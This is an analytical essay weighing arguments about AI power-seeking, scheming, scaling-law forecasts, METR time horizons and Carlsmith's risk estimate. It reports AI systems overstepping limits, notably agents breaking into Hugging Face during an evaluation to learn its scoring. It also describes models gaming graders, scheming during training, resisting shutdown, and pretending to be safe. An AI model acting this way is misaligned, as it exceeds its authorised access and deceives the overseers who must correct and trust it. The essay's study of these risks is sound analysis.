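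The assumption of optimality was easier to drop. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that produces a decision from adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* if rearranging the settings can switch its choice from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B. Suppose each setting that leads to A can be rearranged into n settings that lead to B, and all the resulting settings are distinct. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the example above, swapping Off's reward with that of X, Y or Z in each of the 6 assignments that favor Off yields the 18 assignments that favor going. This result is both more general and stronger than the original theorem, which guaranteed only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger set of options.

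A procedure isn't retargetable if it always picks the same action or is too weak to reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with many traps and few rewards. An older learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so changing the reward couldn't make it prefer the rooms beyond. A better explorer could find those rooms, and its behavior would then depend on what they contained. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and they forecast that trained agents will tend to seek power once those methods are good enough. In 2022 they thought agents were harmless in this respect because the agents couldn't learn such complex plans.

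The hardest part of getting from the theorem to a forecast is estimating which goals an agent will have. Turner and colleagues point out that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary one is a poor guess. Suppose the developers in the example want the agent to stop. With 90% probability they give it a goal that favors stopping, and otherwise the rewards are assigned to the end states in random order. The chance that going is optimal is then 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%, and only the 0.75 comes from the theorem.

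Counting may also be the wrong way to think about useful goals. Developers build AI systems to do things, and as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. That is a good reason to expect some resistance to shutdown even from systems whose goals were chosen carefully rather than drawn at random. But it doesn't extend to everything on Bostrom's list. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would have to keep running until it got back from the store, but hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only make the person wait longer.

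Even a well-chosen reward function may not become the network's goal. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes this condition explicit, predicting power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". He later called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment, but he still thought the work on retargetability might apply to realistic systems.

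By March 2024 Turner had rejected much of the wider argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would threaten human existence without anyone directing them toward a large-scale task. He still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them such tasks, about companies handing economic decisions to AI under competitive pressure, and about misuse by governments. He had not withdrawn the theorems, which remain true. Recent work often cites them with care. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes them as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent", and notes that the 2021 theorem covers most, not all, reward functions under symmetry assumptions.

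### How much follows from random goals

Gallow grants the assumption that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, because it is compatible with the count above. Off is as likely to beat X as to lose to it, and the same goes for Y and Z, but Off beats all three only a quarter of the time. The probability that the agent takes a given first step depends on how many of the possible plans begin with that step.

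Gallow accepts this, and he finds that random desires favor choices that allow more choices later. They also favor actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, keeping one's desires as they are. He finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the finding about keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

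An agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to stay alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Human extinction is just as hard to infer from a bias toward more choices, because other people create many of an agent's choices.

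Thorstad argues that showing that agents will pursue power is far from enough to make the case for catastrophe. They would have to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people, for example, like to be paid, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power and still not destroy its rivals, because it gives some weight to the people who live in them.

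The theorem was not meant to prove this stronger claim. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a system would try. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They offer this as an extrapolation, and write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes it from others.

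One of Thorstad's objections is about what counts as an option. He replaces Off with a closed network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways. If Dreamland has nine states, then 9 of the 12 end states in the example are harmless, and 75% of reward assignments favor going there. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make most agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if it fails because a sensible agent would value all nine states about equally, the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown is doubtful too. The theorem is true of both models, but someone who applies it has to decide whether nine ways of counting sheep are nine options or one, and that depends on which goals are likely.

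He also denies that we can learn much about any particular agent from the count. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of bad rearrangements without making a crime any more likely. Thorstad thinks training could make an AI system similarly reliable, and he reports that GPT-4o, given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. The refusal is decent evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about how a system behaves during a long task when nobody asks it about such a plan.

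In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea without assuming that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards. He finds that power is a convergent goal, but that it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goal. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would be at least as well placed as any other, whatever its goal. So the if-then claim is strongest for systems that could realistically take over, and a forecast needs an estimate of how likely such systems are.

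### Whether training draws goals at random

In a February 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed an argument about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to that argument, almost any long-range goal could motivate a schemer to behave well, while only a few goals are the ones developers intended, so a model that does well in training is probably a schemer.

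Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and then sees 100 new pictures. There are 2^100 ways to label them, all compatible with a perfect record on the old pictures, and only about one in 65 quadrillion gets at least 90 of the new ones right. Counting therefore implies that a network would almost never do this well, but networks routinely do, because training makes some solutions far more likely than others. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains a separate goal that could be almost anything while its behavior stayed the same.

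Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI with a creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Both arguments treat a process that builds on earlier successes as if it were a single random draw. AI developers start from human data and earlier systems, so most possible minds are irrelevant to what they will build.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. He argued that a sound counting argument counts the settings of a network's parameters, or the programs they encode, rather than patterns of behavior. Suppose one well-behaved solution corresponds to 10 million settings, and each of a thousand badly behaved ones corresponds to a thousand. Counting solutions would suggest a 1-in-1,001 chance of good behavior, but if training were equally likely to find any of these settings, the chance would be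 about 91%. Other numbers could make bad behavior more likely. This reply preserves counting as a method, but the conclusion now depends on facts about networks that nobody can learn just by thinking about how many goals are possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, had argued in 2022 that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behavior on every training task. Gyges calls this a better argument but still a counting argument, because it depends on there being so many wrong goals. That seems only half right, because Yudkowsky's point is also a reason to doubt that training favors the intended goal. If training does favor it, the number of wrong goals matters less.

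Belrose and Pope's argument refutes the bridging claim that a trained network's goal is like a random draw. It does not challenge the theorem about reward functions, or refute the if-then claim that a model with an ambitious, long-range goal would have reasons to scheme. It therefore removes the support for a forecast of disaster based only on the random draw, but not for one based on what training rewards or on people deliberately building ambitious agents.

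They went further, however, and suggested that people should assign a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less to scheming emerging spontaneously. Discrediting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify a number that low. Future training would also have to shape goals about as reliably as current training shapes answers to new questions, including in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When the agent was placed where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had generalized in a way that was far from random but wasn't what the researchers wanted. The forecast is also limited to "spontaneous" scheming. If training rewards a model for satisfying its grader, as in the o3 experiments described earlier, a reader could reasonably decide that any scheming that follows isn't spontaneous.

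Gyges states his condition more explicitly. He finds it hard to see how things could go suddenly wrong "so long as we are taking relatively incremental steps", but adds that they could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudged how large a step they had taken, or how well they understood the systems they already had. Someone who expects large steps could accept this optimistic if-then claim and still be a pessimist.

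### Amodei and the reply about true power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the same dispute in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. In his view, the argument rests on a hidden assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found them to be far more psychologically complex. Amodei objected to the claim that power-seeking is inevitable and to the bridging claim behind it, but he did not dismiss the danger, and he proposed what he considered a more moderate and robust account of how a model might come to seek power.

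A critic replied that it is no coincidence that current systems neither fit the theory very well nor pose much danger. The critic argued that such dynamics show up in markets, biology and computer security, and will show up in AI once it is powerful enough. If power-seeking doesn't emerge in some form, the critic said, the system "won't actually be sufficiently powerful for what you want to do". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had earlier suggested, more cautiously, that evidence of power-seeking was weak because models weren't yet capable or goal-directed enough.

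Whether the critic's reply is true by definition depends on what "powerful" means. If a system doesn't count as truly powerful until it seeks power, the reply can't be wrong, and it predicts nothing. Every harmless system, however capable, would count as not yet powerful. This is the kind of shielding described earlier, where astronomers could always have explained away a missing planet. All the uncertainty would then be about the condition, namely how likely anyone is to build a "truly powerful" system in this sense.

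If "powerful" refers to something people can check without looking at motives, such as running a company at a profit for a year, the reply becomes a real claim and might be false. Another reader gave the example of a programming agent that recognizes, in theory, that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software. The agent just writes the code, because training has shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the code exists. On this view, a system could, like many capable people, fully understand the argument for seizing power and not be moved by it.

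The critic answered that it doesn't matter how particular AI systems think, because choosing actions for their consequences is extremely powerful in general. Most of the evidence offered for this claim comes from competitive fields where success has no upper limit. Researchers could test whether it also holds for the jobs people want AI to do. They could set a level of performance in advance, then check whether the systems that reach it take resources or access that the job doesn't require.

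The critic also made a separate argument that doesn't depend on any definition. Even if one company builds a capable system that doesn't seek power, somebody else could build a stronger one that does. This changes the forecast from what AI systems in general will be like to what at least one of them will be like. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of building a power-seeking system of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%. But the argument also requires that power-seeking gives a system an advantage, that someone builds such a system by accident or on purpose, and that the other systems and their owners can't contain it.

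### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This resembles the behavior that Omohundro and Bostrom described, since the agents obtained unauthorized access and information as a means to something else. It is also evidence against the view that trained networks never act on such incentives.

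The theorem does not depend on evidence, and this case reveals little about "most" goals. The agents all came from one company's training, so even a large number of them is closer to one example than to many. They also apparently had a narrow aim, which was to learn how an evaluation is scored. That aim fits a long-range plan for power no better than it fits Shah's expectation of systems that care about the task in front of them, though the harm to outsiders was real either way. A better test of the bridging claim would be to train otherwise similar agents toward many different goals, including some for which extra access is useless, and record how often each agent takes that access.

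## Compute scaling

Worries about power-seeking mainly concern very capable AI systems, so a forecast also needs a claim about whether and when developers will build them. Many forecasters start from an if-then claim that researchers have measured unusually well. If a developer increases the *compute* (the total amount of calculation) used to train a language model by a given factor, and chooses the model's size and the amount of data well, the model's prediction loss falls by a predictable amount.

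Prediction loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 1, and log 7, or about 1.95, if it always gave that token a probability of 1/7.

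### Two versions of the law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a power law as compute rises:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Another tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is why people call them laws.

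In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Developers who had followed the 2020 advice had therefore not met the law's condition that size and data be chosen well.

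The 2022 paper also fitted a new formula, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the compute lets a developer multiply both by about 3.2. The loss is then 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86, a fall of just under 4%. The older formula would have predicted 11%. Most of the difference comes from the 1.69, a floor that training cannot lower because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss above the floor falls by 29%.

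How far the loss falls depends on how researchers fit the curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reanalyzed the Chinchilla results and put the floor at about 1.82. By its estimates, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 3%.

Both papers dealt with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that performance in this kind of training follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, with a ceiling that depends on the training method. Researchers have now found regularities in both kinds of training, but these don't combine into one law that predicts a model's ability from its compute budget. There is also no settled explanation of why the pretraining law holds.

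### From the law to a forecast

The scaling law relates loss to compute, regardless of when the compute becomes available, so a forecast based on it needs several additional claims. Some of these rest on trends, namely the steady growth of compute and the growth in the length of task that models can do. Others are mostly guesses, including how far success on test tasks carries over to real jobs and how capable AI must be before it could replace an engineer or a scientist.

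The first gap is between loss and ability. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute raises the probability the model typically assigns to the right token from about 14.4% to 15.5%. Those two numbers don't show whether the bigger model can do arithmetic. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a reasoning problem, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. Its reasoning would be much better, but the average loss would fall by only 0.0045, about a sixteenth of the fall in the example. That larger fall could come entirely from better guesses about names and punctuation.

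Small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, with no chance to fix mistakes, it finishes the task 13% of the time. At 99.3% per step it finishes about half the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. This is a plausible mechanism for rapid growth in what models can do, but it assumes that accuracy per step improves, which doesn't follow from the scaling law.

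### METR's time horizon

METR, the organization that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, skips loss altogether and measures tasks. People with the relevant skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR treats the time they need as the measure of difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

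p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. It measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the model runs. The horizon is shorter at higher levels of reliability. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours.

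GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of nearly two hours in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might make the horizon jump to eight hours by August 2025, but it didn't, and progress was only somewhat faster than before.

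The following spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the trend's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland) in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They cited a steeper trend on a new version of METR's task set, results from new models and further analysis of the existing data.

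People have also underestimated progress by trusting the trend too little. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. In February its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, one doubling short of her forecast with more than ten months to go. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, "My forecasts for software engineering capabilities already feel much too conservative."

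### When month-long tasks would arrive

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The arrival date depends on how long each doubling takes and how far along models already were. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table gives dates for both ends of that interval and for the central estimate, counting from the model's release in February 2026.

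| Doubling time | If the horizon was 5.3 hours | If it was 12 hours | If it was 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |
| 135 days (about 4.5 months) | December 2027 | July 2027 | August 2026 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |

In the middle column, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 11 months. In the bottom row, uncertainty about a single model's horizon moves it by 15 months, and at the slowest rate by two years. Over a period this short, where the line starts matters at least as much as the doubling time, which people argue about a lot.

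The starting point is so uncertain because long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its January set, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the errors grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from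 METR.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons was therefore probably easy to achieve. But outside that range, difficulty rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time. The leading models were past the flat stretch by 2025, so it can't easily explain why horizons have grown so fast since.

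A slowdown could instead come from the compute budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If reinforcement learning gets 1% of the compute, a developer can give it 50 times as much by reallocating the existing budget. Once it gets half, shifting the rest would only double it, and further growth has to come from a bigger total. This kind of forecast is useful because it includes both the cause of the fast trend and when that cause should run out.

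### Test tasks and real jobs

Software tasks with checkable answers suit both METR's measurements and developers' training methods. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker performance on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is poorly defined or takes a long time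 to confirm.

The gap looks large inside AI companies too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% reliability. For the same models, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the doubling time is four months. If real work improved at the same rate as the benchmark, the gap would delay the forecasts by that long without refuting them. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, and at that rate the delay keeps getting longer. The comparison is uncertain because Naam's benchmark figures are reconstructed from models' scores on a broader index, and because employees may split up long jobs before handing them to an AI. Still,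 reading "month-long tasks by 2027" as "a month of an employee's work by 2027" relies on a bridging claim that the best available data counts against.

The choice of endpoint also matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Their doubling times differed by half a month, which adds up to only ten months even over 20 doublings, so most of the two-year gap must come from other assumptions. One is the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo had just cut his estimate of it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months. METR's data can't be used to determine whether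 one year or three is right.

### Whether the inputs keep growing

All of these dates also assume that the trend continues. If this requires four times as much training compute each year, and a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, spending on the largest training run has to nearly triple annually. It would rise from $1 billion to about $190 billion in five years. If chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, power use would grow by the same factor, from 100 megawatts to 19 gigawatts. Under the 2022 paper's rule, the run would need 32 times as much data. Better algorithms or AI that speeds up AI research (discussed in a later section) could reduce all of these numbers. But the trend also depends on whether investors, utilities and governments decide to keep providing the money and power.

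The blogger Scott Alexander is one of the best-known defenders of extrapolating anyway. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he accepts that every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-shape, or sigmoid, but objects that people keep predicting it will flatten right away. Forecasters did this for years with the spread of solar power, and a team from Wharton did it with METR's chart in early 2026, just before the next model scored well above their curve. These examples are good warnings, but a list of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, and one of Alexander's own examples, the airspeed record, did level off.

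Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. In the law's simplest form, the probability that a t-year-old trend lasts at least s more years is t/(t + s). Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019. A seven-year-old trend has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

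AI progress in general may be seven years old, but the faster growth in time horizons dates only from about 2024, so by Lindy's Law it has a 50% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's Law therefore supports the claim that models will keep getting better much more strongly than it supports a four-month doubling time, and most of the alarming forecasts depend on that doubling time. Alexander prefers explicit models of chips, money and algorithms where they exist. He reports that the people who build them expect the current rate of scaling to be sustainable for another few years, and he admits that nobody knows why scaling laws work or whether they might stop.

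### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this way of looking at AI rests on a confused idea of intelligence. In September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such events reward clever put-downs, and set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

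Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single scale from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He holds that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had made the case more fully in 2022 in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, where he defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." By that definition, a basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Pinker concluded that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets."

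In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that this progress will at some point take AI past human level. He accused Pinker of finding further progress implausible at every stage since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and offered three predictions as proof.

The 2022 prediction is the most specific. Critics had caught GPT-3 making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and Alexander had argued that bigger models would stop making them. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." He was wrong, since GPT-4 had no trouble with such sums. Alexander notes that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

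An interviewer for the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023) asked Pinker what would happen if these systems got better, perhaps exponentially. "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve," he said. Alexander quotes only the first half, but the second half shows that Pinker expected progress, as did his remark about better gadgets the year before. Whether he was right about exponential improvement depends on the measure. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, and faster since Pinker spoke than before, but prediction loss improves by a few percent for every tenfold increase in compute.

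### Whether the failed predictions refute the claim about intelligence

They don't refute it directly, and Pinker had said in advance that they wouldn't. Right after doubting that bigger models would avoid the blunders, he added that "even if they do", this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence.

But Pinker's reason for doubt is now weaker. He thought GPT-3 blundered because it lacked a model of the world, and that enormous amounts of text could at best compensate for this. Even if intelligence is a mechanism, we can't predict anything from that without a claim about what a given mechanism can't do. Pinker's claim was that a text predictor lacks the parts that common sense requires. Either these systems acquired those parts in training, or they never needed them. Both possibilities are consistent with his view of intelligence, but they leave him less reason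 to use it to predict where AI will stop.

Alexander also attacks the view itself. He says that across generations of models, those best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills. He compares this to *g*, the general factor behind the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, and cites studies that found something like it in rats and primates. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because newer models have more of nearly everything, including compute, data and training on particular skills, and any two abilities that both improve over time will be correlated across generations. In 2022, Pinker had likened *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but doesn't explain how cars move.

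That is a fair reply, but Alexander doesn't need to explain how cars move to reasonably expect faster ones if horsepower has gone up every year. He can't infer from horsepower that a car will eventually fly, though, and the two men are really arguing about whether the human abilities AI still lacks are more like speed or more like flight. METR's results on judgment are some evidence for Pinker, since the models that had improved so much at software still hadn't designed one evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

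### Whether "each generation will be better" is a mechanism

Alexander's claim that "each GPT generation will be better than the last" describes a trend. More compute lowers prediction loss, which partly explains the trend but doesn't explain why lower loss makes a model better. This also continues only as long as somebody keeps paying for more compute. The claim is a little too safe, because a company doesn't have to call a disappointing model the next generation. The naming alone nearly guarantees that each generation will be better, though not by how much.

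To get from there to AI above human level, Alexander argues that progress must level off eventually but that we have no good reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, including just below human ability. This is a good reply to someone confident that AI will stall soon. It is weaker as a positive forecast, because having no reason to put the ceiling below human level isn't a reason to put it above. Lindy's Law helps only partly, since we can use it to estimate the probability that the trend lasts some number of years, but not to predict which abilities AI will gain in that time.

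In 2022, Aaronson argued that superintelligence is at least possible, since an AI that simulated Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original would surely count. Pinker answered that science also has to wait for particle accelerators, space probes, laboratories and clinical trials, so making scientists a thousand times faster wouldn't speed up science by as much. He is right, because if experiments take up even a tenth of the time a discovery needs and only the thinking gets faster, discoveries come at most ten times as fast. But a tenfold speedup of science would still be extraordinary, and Alexander's argument doesn't require an omniscient machine.

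One of Pinker's forecasts follows much more closely from his view of intelligence than the ones Alexander picked. In the 2023 interview he said that what we have now, "and probably always will have," are devices that beat humans at some challenges and not at others. So far this has held up. It could fail without any change in what intelligence is, because a large enough collection of gadgets might cover everything people do. Whether that collection counts as a general intelligence would matter little to someone who has lost a job to it or worries about losing control of it.

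In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" This is a good question for Pinker too. Pinker wrote in September that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about who persuades an audience. He could list the tasks at which he expects people to stay ahead of AI, Alexander could say when he expects AI to overtake people at each one, and they could check the list every year.

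## Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities

Someone who could forecast AI capabilities perfectly would still need several more claims to forecast a disaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists those claims and gives each one a probability. His report is the fullest attempt to turn if-then claims about AI into a forecast.

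Carlsmith asks how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power will have permanently taken control away from people. He focuses on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what more power would do for them. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, whether or not it kills everyone.

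The table gives his premises in order. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it hold. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Final product if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
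| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

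Only the first premise is a forecast. The other five are if-then claims, each conditional on all the earlier premises, so he can multiply all six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is his forecast of about 5%.

Much of his doubt concerns the third and fifth premises. Instrumental convergence gives an APS system with the wrong goals a reason to seek power, but Carlsmith thought it might not be that hard to train most of this tendency away, at least for the situations a system would actually meet. He also expected testing to catch many problems, and companies to be wary of systems they couldn't trust. But a system might pretend to be safe, or be so profitable that somebody deployed it anyway.

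The fifth premise depends on how people respond to such failures. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which would be terrible but far from the end of human control. Failures on that scale would probably lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Carlsmith points out that high-profile nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He thought corrections like this could well be enough to keep humans in control, though less so if AI improves too fast for people to learn from each failure.

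The product excludes any catastrophe in which one of the premises is false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios. He doesn't count catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

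### How far the product moves

Making any single premise certain raises the product to 12.8% at most, while setting any one to zero makes the product zero. Adding ten percentage points to every premise (capping the last at 100%) gives 12.7%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also had doubts about the exercise because such specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

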